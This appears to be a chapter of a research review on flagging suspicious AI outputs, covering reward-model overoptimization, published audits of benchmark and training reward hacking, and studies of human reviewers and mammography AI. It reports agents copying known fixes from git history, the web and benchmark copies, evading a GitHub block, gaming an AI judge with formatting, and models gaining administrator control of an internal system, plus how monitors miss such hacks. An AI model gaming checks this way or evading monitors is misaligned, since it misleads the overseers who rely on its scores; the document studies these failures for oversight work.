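The detector flags hardly any of the examples the model had seen in training, and on two datasets it flags unseen examples more often. This helps in searching for backdoors, because ordinary training data does not cause false alarms, but the detector would be useless as a test for memorised items. A leaked question that appears a few times in the training data could raise a model's score without being flagged.

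Heavier exposure to a dataset may leave a model with locked-in confidence. A Qwen model set off false backdoor alarms on 19 percent of clean common-sense questions, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had already trained on that dataset or a similar one. They did not check, but if they are right, the alarms were detecting contamination. Locked-in confidence can show that a model has trained on something repeatedly, but not whether the cause was a backdoor or contamination.

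### Errors among the highest-rated outputs

Training on human preferences has a more diffuse fault than the separate loopholes planted in the experiments so far. The score comes from a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and is always somewhat wrong. Choosing the highest-scoring answers therefore also selects for the reward model's errors, as in the earlier example of the training runs with a bug.

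*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement. Its scores, called the gold reward, were used to label comparisons, and smaller proxy reward models were trained on those labels. When a language model was then optimized to score well on a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

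One way to push is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy rates highest. For this method the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual output. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for this method equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

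Well-behaved random error, the kind behind the optimizer's curse, would slow the rise in gold reward but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues infer that the proxies also had errors of another kind. More comparison data and larger proxies both improved the results, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons. If K is the KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the true average gain cannot exceed

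σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Past a certain point K stops mattering, and only more data can raise the limit, though very slowly. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 3,000 comparisons would cap the gain at 4.2 standard deviations, and 300,000 at 5.2. Results from experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters fitted the predicted shape closely, with R² between 97 and 99 percent.

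This suggests a principled way to use high scores as a trigger during training. If the average gain in a reward model's scores is larger than its data could support, some of the gain must be error, regardless of how the outputs look. The exact limit depends on assumptions that real answers will not meet, such as independent quality, so it is only a rough guide for overseers.

#### Correcting the reward model at the top

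The reward model's errors do the most damage among the highest-rated answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this with a simple model in *Chasing the Tail*. They rank answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and let the reward model put them in the wrong order. Training weights each answer in proportion to e^(u/β), where u is the answer's position in the reward model's order and a smaller β means harder optimisation (this β is unrelated to Gao's). At β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63 percent of the total weight and the bottom tenth gets about 0.01 percent.

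Suppose the reward model ranks the worse half of answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half. As optimisation gets stronger, the trained model's chance of beating the original rises from 50 to about 63 percent, then falls back towards 50, because training now favours answers of middling quality. If the reversal is in the worse half instead, the win rate approaches 100 percent and the mistake eventually has no effect on it.

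Zhang, Wang and colleagues then measured a real reward system in which GPT-4.1 writes a list of criteria for each question and a smaller model checks answers against it. The system agreed with GPT-4.1's direct judgement on 66 percent of pairs of answers from a weak model but only 40 percent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as mistakes, so 40 percent is not worse than guessing. The gap arises partly because good answers are harder to tell apart.

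Their remedy was to show GPT-4.1 two excellent answers, ask what distinguished them, and add its answer to the criteria. After four such pairs, agreement rose from 40 to 49 percent on the stronger model's answers, but only from 66 to 69 percent on the weaker model's. Four pairs of more varied answers gave 48 and 70 percent. In training on medical questions, the varied pairs raised the win rate against a reference model from 22 to 34 percent, and over-optimisation still caused a decline, but much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, which probably inflated the win rates, but scores on a medical benchmark with criteria from experts also improved, from 0.30 to 0.35.

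This is a good reason for an overseer with a limited budget to review highly rated outputs during training even when nobody suspects cheating. Mistakes about top-rated answers affect training much more than mistakes about poor ones, because they teach the model to produce more answers of the same kind. The reviewer should compare top-rated answers with one another, since checking only that each is acceptable would not correct errors in their ranking.

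### Shortcuts that leave no signature

Planted faults tend to be cruder than natural ones. In one of the programming loopholes used to test TRACE, the scorer accepted any program that contained the word "else", and models wrote programs with large numbers of pointless "else" statements. Wang, Joshi and colleagues say that real loopholes are likely to be subtler. The detection rates above are therefore probably higher than they would be for natural faults. The drop in reviewers' performance between contest problems and SWE-bench tasks gives some idea of how sharply detection rates can fall.

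When Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised a planted answer as a sum that the model had to work out, the model tended to write the calculation down, which made the cheating easier to catch for a reviewer reading its reasoning. A detector of early reward and a reviewer of reasoning may therefore each catch cheating that the other misses. Using either to penalise a model during training is riskier, because the model may learn to hide the signs of cheating while continuing to cheat.

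The high-score trigger has a more basic problem, because cheating often produces an ordinary score. In *EvilGenie*, some agents copied in answers and still failed the visible tests. Wang, Li and colleagues mention a coding model with a reported score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, a good but believable result, that had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history.

Suppose an agent honestly solves 60 of 100 independent tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. If it cheats on five of the tasks it would have failed, it scores about 65. A trigger set at 70 would usually miss this, and one set at 65 would also flag about a fifth of honest runs. Here an overseer would do better to look for cheating directly, by reading the transcripts or planting a few impossible tasks, than to rely on the score.

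## Audits of high-scoring runs in training and benchmarks

In the cases described here, AI developers noticed something odd in their own results, or went looking for it, and published what they found. With one exception, nobody had planted the faults. These accounts are less controlled than experiments, but they give some idea of how often a suspicious score leads people to a real problem and how often they find the problem some other way.

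### A 20-point rise over a weekend

One Monday, staff at Poolside, a company that builds coding models, found that a training run had gained about 20 points over the weekend on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark on which agents had misjudged their own patches. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that the new score of about 64 percent would have put the unfinished model, Laguna M.1, at the top of the public leaderboard, above much larger models. The team immediately suspected reward hacking because the model's results on other benchmarks had not made a similar jump.

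The cause was easy to find. Each SWE-bench Pro task restores a real software project to its state just before somebody fixed a bug, and the agent has to write the fix. But the task files still contained the project's later history, recorded by the version-control program git. The agent searched that history for words from the task, found the original fix and read it. Poolside removed the later history.

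The team then read samples of the agent's work and found more hacks. In some runs, the agent tried to download the project from GitHub, where most open-source code is kept, and look for the fix there. Poolside tried blocking GitHub, which was awkward because parts of the benchmark needed it for set-up. Agents then looked for solutions in web archives, package registries and other code-hosting sites. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

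Some cases were hard to classify. In one task from another benchmark, the agent searched for similar problems and found a small program on its author's website, which it used as inspiration but did not copy directly. Adams and colleagues do not call this cheating, because they consider recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one a large part of a programmer's skill.

The score therefore led Poolside to the leaked history, but Poolside found the other hacks by reading. AI agents it had set to review samples found some of these directly. Poolside could have found even the leaked history without the score. Somebody had reported the same leak in SWE-bench Pro the year before, so checking the task files for known leaks would have exposed it before the weekend.

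Still, the jump was a useful warning sign. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, chance alone moves a score near 44 percent by only about 2 points, so luck could not explain a 20-point jump. The team could also compare the score with the run's recent scores and its results on other benchmarks. If the model had learned to read the history gradually over two months, the team might have mistaken the same gain for progress.

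Poolside reports that the released version of Laguna M.1 scored 49.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the company used the repaired task files for its published scores, then checked the runs with an AI judge and by hand and found no significant hacking. The score jump occurred in a different version of the model, so the difference of about 15 points is only a rough measure of how much the leak raised the score.

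### When the other benchmark rises too

Poolside was lucky that its other benchmarks did not share the fault to the same extent. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a run in which scores jumped on two sets of questions at once. Su trained each of four small models on four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o marked its answers. After about 400 training steps, its score on HotpotQA rose from roughly 30 to 95 percent, and its score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, rose from about 5 to 95 percent.

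GPT-4o also marked the answers to the held-out questions, so those scores misleadingly suggested that the model had learned a great deal. Su took the model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training and checked whether each contained the reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 31 percent of the answers, well below the peak on the training curve, but only 7 percent contained the reference answer. About 85 percent of the accepted answers were wrong by this test.

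The judge was consistent, giving nearly the same score in each of five repeat markings. Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing their content, which raised most of their scores by 7 to 13 points. The suspect model had come to use a layout that the judge scored highly. Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem since.

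A second benchmark therefore helps check a jump in scores only if its weakness differs from the first one's. New questions scored by the same grader will reproduce the grader's mistakes, just as the held-out samples in the cancer study reproduced the normalisation error.

### Copied fixes among successful runs

In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models, published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit that did not depend on anyone noticing a strange score. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix or worked one out. The auditor was shown the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed, so success could not influence its verdict.

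Agents had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of the successful runs. Most often they found the accepted change on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word. Fewer searched the git history, as Poolside's had. One found a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and official solutions.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and internet access limited to a list of approved sites for installing software packages. Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

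#### How many of the copied fixes the model needed

Opus had copied nearly two-thirds of its successes, yet it lost only about a sixth of its score when it could no longer copy. Most of the time it must have copied a fix that it could have written. A rough estimate takes three steps:

1. A score of 87.1 percent on 731 tasks is about 637 successes. If 63 percent were copies, Opus copied about 401 and worked out 236.
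2. A score of 73.0 percent is about 534 successes.
3. Assume that with the leaks closed Opus still solved the same 236 tasks and still failed the 94 that it had failed before. The other 298 successes must then come from the 401 that it had copied.

On that assumption, Opus could have solved about 74 percent of the copied tasks unaided. The assumption cannot be exactly right, because an agent rarely solves the same set of tasks twice. But even if Opus had solved all 94 of the tasks it failed earlier on its second attempt, it would have solved 204 of the copied tasks, or just over half. If closing the internet also made it fail some of the 236, for instance by cutting off documentation, the figure would be above 74 percent. The estimate relies on the auditor's verdicts, and Jain does not report how often a person would have disagreed with them.

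A success reached by a suspect route is not necessarily undeserved. When an agent copies a fix, its success is not evidence for or against its ability to write one. Removing every copied success would have given Opus a score of 32 percent, 41 points below its score with the leaks closed. Ignoring the copying would have overstated the score by 14 points, so removing the flagged successes would have made the score less accurate than doing nothing. It is better to repeat the task with the route closed.

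How an agent gets its answer sometimes matters in itself. An agent that looks up an answer after being told not to has disobeyed, even if it could have solved the task without looking. In training, rewarding a copied answer also makes the model more likely to copy again. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, comments on Cursor's audit that developers can correct an inflated score by tightening the test, but have to retrain a model that has learned to retrieve answers. Developers therefore need to check for copying earlier when training a model than when testing a finished one.

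#### Similar scores, different amounts of copying

Cursor also tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. The table gives five with similar scores.

| Model and effort setting | Score with leaks open | Score with leaks closed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
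| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium | 77.33% | 75.72% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

A trigger based on the score would have treated these five much alike. With the leaks closed, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 rose from fifteenth to eighth. The score had some value as a signal, since the two highest scores, both from Opus 4.8, also lost the most points (9.1 and 8.2). But an overseer who looked only at the top of the table would have missed Composer. Hacking attempts also became more common when Cursor's prompt told a model to keep working without stopping.

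### Examining every success

Some developers examine every run that passes, not only those with high scores. This is a high-score trigger with the threshold set at passing. It is practical because an AI model reviews the runs.

*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes such a system for GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to make real software run faster. A patch counts if the program still works correctly and the patch achieves at least 95 percent of the speedup from an expert's patch. For each patch that meets both conditions, the system gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a written definition of cheating. GPT-5 judges the patch several times independently, and the system uses the majority verdict.

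On average, about 30 percent of a model's attempts were reward hacks, and 18 percent of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. In one hack that passed, Claude had to speed up a test of whether a list of row numbers was consecutive. Its patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers, so it would accept 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 and return the wrong rows. The correctness tests included no such list.

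Fewer hacks passed as GSO's threshold for speed gains rose, and at the full 95 percent threshold they made up only 1 to 5 percent of attempts. Crude tricks evidently don't make software as fast as an expert can. But part of the fall is automatic, because the rate counts hacks as a share of all attempts, and fewer patches of any kind pass a stricter threshold. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

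Shetty and Jain tuned their detector by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. They would have found honest patches that it had wrongly flagged, though they don't say how many. Checking detections could not have shown them the hacks that the detector missed.

#### Judging successes during training

The company Reflection uses a similar check during training. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection tests an agent's patch for a software task in a separate environment, where the agent cannot tamper with the test. If the patch passes, an AI judge examines it for reward hacking, and a hack earns no reward. Beam's training produced over 100 million attempts at tasks of all kinds, far too many for people to read.

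Reflection also uses AI judges to check whether a task or its grader is broken when every attempt fails, and other judges to look for gaps in the tests when attempts succeed suspiciously. For science questions taken from online forums, if several attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, the team took this as a sign that the reference was wrong. Here, strong agreement triggers a review of the answer key instead of the model. The organisers of TheoPhysEval ended up doing this kind of review by hand.

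If such a judge misses a hack, training rewards the hack, and if it wrongly flags an honest solution, the model gets no reward for doing the work properly. The published account doesn't report how often either error occurs.

#### High reward for little work

Accio's check on Occamy-1.0, a model for multi-step office tasks, comes closest to the high-score trigger as people usually propose it. The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes automatic detectors that look for tampering and compare attempts with one another. One warning sign is an unusually high reward for little work.

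Flagging high-scoring runs that took unusually few steps seems better than flagging high rewards alone, because cheating usually saves effort. TRACE measured how early a reward became available for the same reason. But a capable agent also finishes an easy task quickly, so it would help to compare attempts at the same task. An attempt that earns full marks in a tenth of the usual steps is odd however hard the task is.

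After the flagging step in Accio's procedure, a reviewer reads every run in context, a second reviewer independently checks any that look suspicious, and the team examines the most serious cases against the raw record of what the agent did. The team confirms a hack only when it can connect a specific action to manipulation of the grading. In its latest audit, Accio confirmed four hacks in 4,352 runs, all from repeated attempts at one task. The team concludes that, for a model of this size, hacking came mainly from faulty tasks and graders rather than strategic deception.

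That conclusion is reasonable, though the strict standard of proof probably lowers the count, and the team leaves cases with missing evidence as unknown. Reviewers read every run, flagged or not, so the result also doesn't show how useful the flag was. Accio does not report whether the flag picked out the four hacks or how many honest runs it also picked out.

Accio also warns against using success to choose training tasks. One task required a broken tool, so an honest agent could not finish it. Agents can still succeed at such a task some of the time by bypassing the tool and reading the service's database directly. Success on a task that should be impossible is a strong warning sign, as it was in *ImpossibleBench*, but a developer who keeps tasks with at least a few successes would select this one for training and reward the exploit.

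### Why the latest high scores are not enough

Each of these checks can catch a hack that shows in a single run, but some hacks become visible only when someone compares many outputs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied training in which an AI judge scores answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. They secretly added a bonus for a quirk, such as praising one's own answer or using certain words. In six of eight training runs, a small Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus. The researchers tracked the score without the bonus, so they knew roughly when the hacking began.

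They then tested several ways of finding the hack from the training logs. A simple AI monitor looked at three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced points in a run. It missed the hacking entirely in three of the six runs, and it also missed three when it could see the scores. A single answer that ends by inviting the reader to "feel free" to ask more looks polite. A reader can spot the problem only by noticing that answers rarely ended this way early in training and now nearly always do.

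An AI agent that could choose which outputs to read, count phrases and compare different stages of training detected the hacking in all six runs, for about five cents per run. General-purpose coding agents also detected it in all six, but were less accurate about when it began.

Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude from these cases that human auditors should not inspect only the latest high-scoring outputs. In one trial, an agent that mainly compared the first and last stages of training recognised the hack but dated it to step 631, although it had started around step 116. The latest top-scoring outputs can reveal a hack once it dominates, but a developer cannot use them to identify which earlier version of the model is still clean enough to go back to. The researchers recommend guessing what the shortcut is, measuring how common it is at widely spaced points in training, and then closely reading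 the outputs from where it starts to rise.

Their benchmark results also support Su's lesson about shared markers. After one model was trained with the bonus for self-praise, its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where another language model picks the better of two answers, hardly changed.

### Faults in the test itself

An agent that behaved honestly can still get an undeserved pass if the tests are too weak to detect an incomplete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them, and OpenAI reviewed each flagged task in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated the task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task,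 which identified 249. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. In most of the other broken tasks, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, or the instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. A pass on those tasks should raise more suspicion than a failure, because the agent met requirements it had not been told about.

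These figures give a rough ceiling for an honest score. Excluding weak tests, about 25 percent of tasks are unfair by the engineers' count and about 23 percent by the agents'. An honest agent that fails all of them cannot score above about 76 percent. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent with the leaks open, well above the ceiling, and 73.0 percent with them closed, just below it.

The close match may be partly luck. An honest agent will sometimes guess an unstated detail, especially if the project follows a convention, and a model may remember a fix from its training data. A score above 76 percent is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating. In the earlier calculation for 50 tests, a perfect score became weaker evidence as honest systems improved. The 76 percent ceiling should move much less as models get better, because it comes mainly from faults in the benchmark.

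Without such a ceiling, the 14 points that Opus gained from the leaks would have looked like two months of ordinary progress. According to OpenAI's figures, the best models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on this benchmark in eight months, or about 7 points a month.

### Missing false-alarm rates

Developers rarely report how many honest high scores these triggers flag, which an overseer needs to know before copying them. Among the audits of scores, Su comes closest to reporting this, with one alarm in 16 runs, which was caused by a real hack. OpenAI reports that engineers confirmed 249 of its filter's 286 flags, but the filter flagged tasks, not results.

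The missing number matters because hacking rates vary so much that the same judge can be much more useful to one developer than to another. METR's judge wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of honest runs and missed 17 percent of hacks. If a judge with those error rates had screened Accio's 4,352 runs, it would have flagged about 200 honest ones and caught three or four hacks. On Opus's 637 successes, it would have caught about 330 copies and flagged 11 honest runs.

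Companies also choose which investigations to publish. A team that looks into a sudden improvement and finds it genuine will probably announce the improvement and never mention the investigation. We therefore can't use the public cases to estimate what share of jumps are hacks, for the same reason that readers couldn't use Francis's early critiques to estimate how common bias was in psychology. Cursor also has a commercial interest in its conclusions, since its post recommends benchmarks built from private code and mentions that Cursor has one. But the post also reports that Cursor's own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, which a company trying only to promote itself would have left out.

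Some of the most serious hacking may not produce a suspicious score. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that OpenAI models in training exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months and eventually gained administrator control. OpenAI learned of it when the system crashed in early July.

Publishing the runs would let outsiders make the missing measurements. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* links to every run from the model's final evaluation, including the unflagged ones. A researcher could read a random sample of the successes, count the hacks that Poolside's judges missed, and run a new detector on the legitimate ones to see how many it wrongly flags.

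## Studies of people reviewing confident AI outputs

Sending a wrong output to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices the error. Confident errors are hard to notice because people tend to believe a system that sounds sure and to overlook rare errors.

### How confidence changes what people accept

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, which are all old models now. When the models explained their answers in their usual way, people's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities, which participants never saw, had an AUROC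 of 0.75 to 0.78.

A second experiment varied the length of the models' explanations and the confidence they expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). People trusted answers more when the explanation expressed more confidence or was longer. The extra length did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

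Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence. People's estimates improved, but their own answers did not. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. Most of them had no expertise in the subjects, so escalating to people like them would not have helped.

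Reviewers do better when they can look things up, but a confident wrong answer still misleads them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Some worked alone, and the rest saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, people working alone were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people who saw its answers with no expression of doubt.

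For another group, the AI began half of its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", regardless of whether those answers were right. This group's overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 64 percent for people to whom the AI never expressed doubt and 74 percent for people without the AI. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

There is little sign in Kim and colleagues' figures that labelling some answers as doubtful makes people trust the unlabelled ones too much. In the group that saw impersonal doubts, people were right on 32.8 percent of the questions where the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, compared with 33.0 percent in the group that never saw doubts.

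Small differences in how an AI expresses confidence can have large effects on how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent of those that began "I am certain it's".

A system's confidence also affects how sure people are of their own decisions. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that seeing a model's answers and confidence raised people's accuracy from 62 to 70 percent, but their confidence from 69 to 85 percent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether it was right, though the difference was less than half a point on a seven-point scale.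 *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which the confidence people gained from the AI lasted after it was no longer available. An overseer should therefore not take a reviewer's certainty as evidence of a careful check.

### When errors are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for targets in artificial baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

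*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It measured sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish targets from everything else, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before reporting a target. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations. This shift was not reliably smaller in radiologists and airport screeners than in novices.

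An invented example shows why people might do this. Suppose a reviewer misses 7 percent of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 7 percent of right ones. In a queue of 1,000 outputs with 10 errors, the reviewer catches about nine errors and raises 69 false alarms. If the reviewer raises the criterion for flagging until the miss rate is 30 percent, with the same sensitivity, they catch seven errors and raise only seven or eight false alarms. This is sensible unless a missed error does more harm than about 27 false alarms. A missed error surely does that much harm in baggage screening, and it may in oversight of AI.

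The size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which quickly taught them how rare targets were. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. Inattention may also contribute to misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to mind wandering, based on tests of 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 percent of images. That would help explain why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

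A high-confidence trigger risks filling the queue with outputs that are nearly always right. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 percent or more. Suppose a queue holds 100 doubtful outputs, 34 of them wrong. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of the errors catches about 31. If the overseer adds 900 confident outputs, nine of them wrong, and the miss rate rises to 30 percent, the reviewer catches about 30 of the 43 errors, despite doing ten times as many reviews. Keeping the two kinds of output in separate queues would at least protect the review of the doubtful ones.

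### Helping reviewers find rare errors

The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This change also increased false alarms.

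**Planting known errors** works on the same principle. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found a benefit, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planting errors takes less work than a second screening, though. Adding 100 known errors to a queue of 1,000 outputs with 10 real ones would raise the error rate from 1 to 10 percent for 10 percent more work. It would also show how many errors the reviewer catches, which an overseer needs to know. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart.

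Experimenters have also falsely told people that they missed targets. Caruso and colleagues describe one study in which this helped people find more rare targets, and another, on mammograms, in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. Lying to reviewers about their work would be hard to keep up in a real workplace.

**Hiding the AI's confidence** from reviewers removes little useful information when outputs were chosen for high confidence, because their scores are all roughly the same. But Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the score is not enough, since a long explanation also raises trust. Showing more detail about uncertainty can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on each token agreed with the AI more often.

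**Asking reviewers for their own judgement first** keeps the AI's answer from shaping their first impression, though it may still shape their final decision. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people who had been least sure of their own switched to the AI's 82 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those who had been most sure. The analysis was exploratory and had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start. It suggests that answering first mainly protects reviewers who know the subject.

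Breast screening provides a far larger test of this last method, and the best evidence on what happens when people look less carefully at cases an AI system classifies with high confidence.

### Mammography with fewer human readings

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing this with a scheme called decision referral. Software scores each examination for how suspicious it looks, classes those with very low scores as normal, and raises an alarm for those with very high scores. Only the examinations in between depend on a radiologist's judgement, so the scheme is purely an uncertainty trigger.

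A simulation tested the scheme, called decision referral, on past German examinations. On data from two sites that the software had not trained on, a single radiologist found 87.2 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4 percent of healthy women. The software alone found 84.6 percent and correctly cleared 91.3 percent. Decision referral did better than either, with 89.8 and 94.3 percent, and cleared 63 percent of examinations automatically. The software was weaker than radiologists overall but stronger on the cases it was confident about.

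The simulation included only cancers that the screening programme had found. Cancers that both radiologists missed were not in the data, so the study could not count confident errors that software and people share. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study.

#### Confident alarms after an independent reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the use of a milder version of the scheme at 12 German sites. Radiologists still read every examination, but those who chose to use Vara's viewer saw a "normal" tag on examinations the software classified as healthy with high confidence. For the most suspicious examinations, the software gave no alert until the radiologist had made a judgement. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong, an alert then marked the suspicious area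 and prompted a second look.

Among 260,739 women screened with the software, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Even so, about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a high yield. The alert is a kind of high-confidence trigger, but it appears only when a radiologist's independent judgement conflicts with the AI's.

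Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI had confidently classified as normal. At the average of 39 seconds per examination, one radiologist would spend about 84 hours reading for every cancer found. Reviewing the alerts would take less than an hour per cancer found, even at five minutes per alert, which is three times the median for examinations of that kind.

The tag may have made people less careful. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. In the group read without the software's help, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that it would have tagged as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The rate was 0.13 per 1,000 when at least one radiologist used the software. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and radiologists chose when to use the software. If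 the difference is real and the tag caused it, radiologists missed about 16 more cancers as a result, far fewer than the alerts helped them find.

#### Trials that cut the number of readings

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with a risk score of 1 to 9 from the software, and two read those with the top score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. In the full trial, radiologists' reading work was 44 percent lower with AI support and the number of cancers found was 29 percent higher, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

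A Spanish trial tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk examinations. All 31,301 women's examinations went through both this strategy and standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. The strategy cut reading work by 64 percent, according to the summary on cancer.fr, but recalled more women for further tests. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that a recall was as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as under standard double reading.

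| Study | Who reads examinations rated low-risk | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sites | Two radiologists, at least one of whom can see the tag | 5.7 and 6.7 | 2.5% fewer |
| MASAI, interim | One radiologist | 5.1 and 6.1 | 2.2%, up from 2.0% |
| Spanish trial | Nobody | 6.3 and 7.3 | 14.8% more |

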